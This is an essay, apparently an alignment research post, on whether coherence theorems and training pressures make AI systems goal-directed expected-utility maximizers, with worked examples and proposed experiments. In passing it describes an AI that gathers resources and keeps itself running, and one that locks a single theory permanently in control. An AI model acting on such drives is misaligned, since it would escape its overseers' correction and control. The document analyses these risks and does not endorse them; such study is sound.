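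Bales concludes that we learn nothing about an AI's behaviour from the claim that it will act as if it maximizes expected utility, unless we also know something about its values. We need to restrict its possible beliefs too. Someone who steps in front of a bus may want to get hurt or may think the road is empty, and a theory that allows any beliefs and any values can't rule out either.

He suggests two ways to find plausible restrictions. If future AI is developed from current methods, we can study what those methods tend to produce. Or we can argue that an AI's utility function will probably be simple, either because simple functions are easier to compute or because successful agents favour simplicity. A simple function might, for example, assign a value of 1 to each chess game the AI wins, with no limit on when, where or how many. An AI with that function would have reasons to gather resources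 and keep itself running, which would be an informative and worrying prediction.

Requiring an agent to be simple does rule out some of Shah's examples. If an agent makes one of ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^80 possible histories after 80 steps, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store a separate random response to each. But a motor connected to a random number generator is very simple, and it isn't goal-directed either.

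These restrictions also remove much of the original argument's appeal, which was that it predicted the behaviour of unfamiliar machines from almost no assumptions. Bales wonders whether, once we know enough about an AI's goals to make the prediction informative, knowing those goals might be more useful than the mathematics. He recommends using expected-utility theory alongside other models.

### Grace's probabilistic reply

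In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace gives the most developed account of what that connection might be.

She points out that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, but a forecast depends on what is likely. Pressure toward coherence could make some behaviour much more common without making any behaviour impossible. Her gym-membership example showed that behaviour can look consistent while the preferences behind it conflict, and she compares this to two parked cars. In one, a couple are enjoying a chat. In the other, a couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other drive. We should expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

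Grace expects that resolving an AI's internal conflicts would make it more goal-directed, for two reasons.

First, she expects an agent that makes its preferences consistent to end up with preferences similar to its old ones. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to develop a desire for one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or for something unrelated. AI systems that have anything like preferences probably start with ordinary ones, about money, points or clicks, and would end up with more consistent versions of those.

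Second, conflicting preferences waste effort. An agent that moves a project one step forward on 60 days out of 100 and one step back on the other 40 makes 20 steps of progress. If it always moved forward, it would make 100, so removing the conflict makes the agent five times as effective at changing the world in that direction.

This seems right for agents that already want something outside themselves. It applies less clearly to an agent whose preferences are odd but consistent. Grace's example is an agent that would trade 15 blue balls for a red ball on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. It has no internal conflict, so it has no reason of its own to change. But its owner might want to change it if the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it's Tuesday.

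Grace calls her claims about reform initially plausible hypotheses and admits that nobody knows how strong these forces are. In the most upvoted comment on Grace's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that we need a definition that separates goal-directed agents from other agents more than we need a stronger probabilistic argument for coherence. If "expected-utility maximizer" describes every agent, then showing that an AI is more likely to be one adds nothing. Grace's appeal to internal preferences partly supplies this definition, but she acknowledges that it isn't obvious what counts as a preference inside a machine.

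### Training needs no exploiter

Much of the evidence about shoppers, shares and prediction markets suggests that exploitation is often too expensive or too limited to remove an inconsistency. The best reply is that training can directly penalize the waste that inconsistency causes, so AI developers don't need anyone to exploit their systems.

Yudkowsky makes this argument in a comment beneath Shah's post. If training grades an AI on later outcomes, strategies that go round in circles will get worse grades. He thinks evolution does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. Some strange preference over whole histories could justify going in circles, but he thinks this reply misses the point because neither training nor evolution rewards that preference.

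A version of his taxi example shows how this works. An agent starts each training episode in Berkeley with $200, and every taxi ride costs $50. At the end, its score is the money it has left, plus $100 if it is in San Jose. The last column gives the scores under a different rule, which pays $100 for every arrival in a city, regardless of where the agent finishes.

| What the agent does | Money left | Score on the end state | Score with $100 per arrival |
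|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in Berkeley | $200 | 200 | 200 |
| Goes straight to San Jose | $150 | 250 | 250 |
| Goes to San Francisco, San Jose and back to Berkeley | $50 | 50 | 350 |

Suppose the agent starts equally likely to follow each of these plans, and each round of training multiplies each plan's probability by its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Under the first rule, the chance of the round trip falls from 33% to 10% after one round, 2.4% after two and 0.5% after three. After ten rounds it is about 1 in 11 million, and the agent goes straight to San Jose 90% of the time. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also make high-scoring behaviour more common.

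No one exploits the agent in this example. The taxi drivers charge a normal fare, and the agent doesn't have to understand its mistake or want to correct it. The coffee drinker was protected because finding a victim would have cost £500. Here no search is needed, because the developer is already running the episodes and recording the scores.

But the same training under the second rule makes the round trip more common. After ten rounds, the agent takes it about 96% of the time. So training that removes round trips when the score depends on where the agent ends up can create them when the score depends on what happens along the way.

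### What the toy theorem assumes

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a result about agents that care only about where they end up. They make four main assumptions:

- The agent chooses an action at each of a fixed number of steps.
- The present state and the action completely determine the next state, so nothing is left to chance.
- The agent always knows which state it is in.
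- Only the final state has value. Nothing that happens earlier counts for anything in itself.

Every policy is optimal if all final states are equally valuable, so the theorem identifies which policies are optimal for some set of values that are not all equal. The proof works backward from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best state the agent can reach from it in one step. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value available.

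Now suppose that an agent could move to either A or B from two different places, and that it moves to A from one and to B from the other. The first move is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and the second only if B is worth at least as much as A. If the policy is optimal, A and B must be worth the same, and so must the final states that the agent goes on to reach from them. Other conflicting choices force other final states to be equal. If these links connect every final state, the policy can be optimal only for an agent that doesn't care how things end. Wentworth and Lorell show that this happens only when the links connect every final state. For any other policy, we can sort the final states into groups, rank the groups by the agent's choices, and use the ranks as values.

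The coffee drinker fails this test if we also assume that they prefer having more money with the same cup. Suppose they have £1 and one swap left before the end. From one lump they would pay a penny for three, from three they would pay a penny for two, and from two they would pay a penny for one. Write V(1, 99p) for the value of finishing with one lump and 99p. Then:

V(1, £1) > V(1, 99p) ≥ V(2, £1) > V(2, 99p) ≥ V(3, £1) > V(3, 99p) ≥ V(1, £1)

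This would make the first amount greater than itself, so no such values exist. Giving each cup different values at different times doesn't solve this, because only the last cup counts.

Wentworth and Lorell consider an agent that could move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. Its policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good. Refusing every swap protects an agent from money pumps but still fails this test, so the test measures whether the agent's choices together steer toward some final states and away from others, rather than whether the agent can be exploited.

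*Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes how to check for this without knowing what the agent is aiming at. In one example, a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and only the final number earns points. A player with 23 can keep it, add 2, subtract 1, or multiply it by 3 and add 1. Under any scoring of the final number, the value of holding 23 at turn five must therefore equal the highest of the values of holding 23, 25, 22 and 70 at turn six. If a trained player values 23 at 40 points at turn five and 70 at 90 points at turn six, its estimates are incoherent.

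### How far the theorem reaches

Wentworth and Lorell expect the theorem to extend to agents that are only approximately optimal. But the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, as almost any real agent would be. They say this limitation is the most important way in which the theorem is a toy.

The more serious objection is that the theorem assumes what the forecast needs to establish. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* points out that coherence theorems usually start with preferences and derive a utility function, whereas this one starts with an agent that is trying to reach valuable outcomes. The commenter accepts that maximizers with familiar goals could be dangerous, but asks why we should expect a superintelligent AI to be one.

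Wentworth answers that an agent can't have much deliberate influence on the distant future while cycling through the same choices about it. To make and carry out long-term plans, it must act approximately as if it were maximizing a utility function over distant things. This is a good answer for an AI that does carry out long-term plans. It also changes the reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, which is now that people will want an AI to have distant effects. The commenter still sees a large gap between an AI that has long-term plans for a resource and one that tries to get as much of it as possible.

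### Where training can leave incoherence

In 2019 the computer scientist Wei Dai listed three ways strong optimization could produce an incoherent agent. The first is that no one can train an agent in every situation. Bales cites this point and says we might expect an AI to resemble an expected-utility maximizer mainly in situations like those it was trained in. Dai adds that training on a sufficiently wide range of situations might produce an agent that explicitly maximizes expected utility, even in new ones. It could be very hard to predict what that agent would be maximizing.

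Dai's second exception comes from researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to train AI systems to use little computing power. If computing is expensive, tolerating an inconsistency may be better than spending computing power to remove it. But computing gets cheaper, and a developer who stopped treating it as expensive could gain a large advantage over those who still did.

The third exception is that the developers may want the agent to be incoherent. Peter Eckersley suggested that an AI unsure about ethics could let a randomly chosen moral theory make each decision. Such an AI might start building a dam on Monday because one theory favours cheap electricity, and demolish it on Tuesday because another favours the river. Dai warns that the agent may not stay incoherent. While following one theory, it could put that theory permanently in control, or it could adopt a compromise that every theory ranks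 above the waste. This compromise would closely resemble the contract between the pizza-eating friends.

Dai's exceptions seem to cover a lot of ordinary cases, because training can remove only what noticeably affects the score. Suppose a preference cycle costs an agent 3p per episode, and its score varies by about £10 from one episode to the next for unrelated reasons. To tell a version with the cycle from one without it, a developer who simply compared average scores would need about 890,000 episodes of each:

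episodes needed ≈ 8 × (typical variation / loss)² = 8 × (£10 / £0.03)²

If the trades that trigger the cycle come up in only one episode in a thousand, the average loss is a thousand times smaller and the developer would need about 890 billion episodes to detect it. A $150 taxi loss would show up almost immediately. Training methods that examine individual steps could find the cycle with much less data, and an agent that learns a general habit of not undoing its own work might stop cycling without anyone detecting the problem. But the training signal is weakest for the small, rare losses that exploiters would also ignore.

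Training can also teach an agent a wasteful cycle that spans episodes. Suppose an agent runs a shop in training. Each episode begins with £100 of stock and ends at closing time, and the score is the cash in the till. The agent learns to sell any leftover stock for whatever it can get. If it then runs a real shop, it might sell £100 of leftover stock for £90 every evening and buy the same stock again for £100 every morning, losing £10 a day, although its behaviour would be perfect by the standard it learned.

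### Showing that an AI cares about outcomes

In a reply to Yudkowsky beneath Shah's post, a commenter divides the argument into two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the AI, for some reason that anyone making the argument has to give. The second is that, if so, a very competent AI will behave in the dangerous ways that people worry about. The commenter says Shah's point is only that both parts are necessary, and accepts that training may make the first true. Developers already reward models for getting the right result when they use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

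Another commenter objects that the term "coherence arguments" covers many arguments, including Yudkowsky's about training, and that critics keep defining it too narrowly. This disagreement is mostly about words. Both sides seem to accept that the theorems alone don't show that an AI will be goal-directed, and that a prediction about how developers will train it could complete the argument. That prediction needs evidence about developers, such as what they pay for and how much they fear losing control.

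An agent can also care about more than outcomes. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour at all times. Suppose Bob could clear a £10,000 debt this year by lying to a customer, or in three years by working honestly, and he chooses three years. This choice would be a mistake under a model that assigns value only to his final bank balance, but Bob also cares about acting honourably.

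A developer could build an AI along the same lines. For example, a trading agent could copy whatever a profit-maximizing program would do, but make no trade when the program's choice would be illegal. A utility function over actions would fit the agent perfectly, and it would earn as much as the program whenever the program stayed within the law. But it wouldn't look for ways round the law, because it does not separately aim for profit. Developers could train such an agent by rewarding each step that an overseer approves of. This is often harder than rewarding results. For example, a trading firm knows its profit every day, but may wait years for a court to rule that a trade was illegal.

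Competition probably favours training on outcomes where they are easy to measure, but that doesn't mean developers will train only on outcomes. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account has strong reasons to care how the agent makes money.

### The play stock market

The commenter who divided the argument into two parts imagines a school classroom to show how much depends on the first part. The students trade in a pretend stock market. They don't care how much fake money they end up with, but they love making prices match funny numbers such as 69 and 666. This market would have plenty of obvious arbitrage opportunities, and nobody would bother to take them.

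Another commenter replies that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who trade more carefully. Suppose a student has $1,000 and repeatedly buys a $60 share for $69 to move the price, then sells it for $60. Each round costs $9, so after about 100 rounds the student can no longer afford a share.

This is a fair point about prices, but it assumes that at least a few students want the money and that the teacher doesn't hand out more. If everyone gets a fresh $1,000 each Monday, the jokers can carry on all year. Going broke also doesn't make a student care about profit, because they spent their fake money on something they enjoyed and might happily do it again.

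The first commenter replies that whether an AI cares almost exclusively about outcomes is what is in dispute. I think this is right to the extent that market discipline works by taking away resources. An AI that amuses or reassures its owner may keep receiving money however badly it trades. An owner who wants profit will replace it, but then the pressure comes from what the owner wants.

### Evidence that could separate the pressures

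Exploiters, training and self-reform could each make an AI more coherent, and these explanations lead to different predictions. Researchers could test them by starting with identical agents that have preference cycles, then changing one condition at a time.

| Possible cause | What researchers would change | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | Whether another party can profit from the agent's cycles | Cycles should disappear first among goods that are cheap to trade |
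| Training | Whether the score depends on final results or on approval of each step | Cycles that lower the score should disappear even without a trading partner |
| Self-reform | Whether the agent can edit its own instructions or train a successor | Cycles should disappear after the agent makes changes, including some that have never cost it anything |

The causes may work together, so the best experiment would include all eight combinations. An agent that loses money to an exploiter, but can't learn from the loss or edit itself, should keep its cyclic preferences and get poorer. If an agent becomes coherent only when its losses feed into training, then training made the change using the signal the exploiter supplied. Researchers would also have to give every group the same amount of training, since extra practice alone could make an agent more consistent.

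Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this. The earlier tests of language models included no exploiter and didn't isolate the effect of training on outcomes. Comparing copies of one model before and after such training, on goods the training never mentioned, would be more informative.

A separate test is needed to check whether coherence leads to goal-directed behaviour. Suppose an agent has learned to deliver parcels through a gate, and researchers lock the gate. An agent that cares about delivery should look for another way in, but one that has learned to follow approved steps may just wait at the gate, however consistent its preferences are. If agents become more likely to find another way in after losing their preference cycles, even when those cycles had nothing to do with parcels, that would support Grace's claim. If they become more consistent but still wait at the gate,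 coherence alone would be a poor reason to expect an AI to pursue goals.
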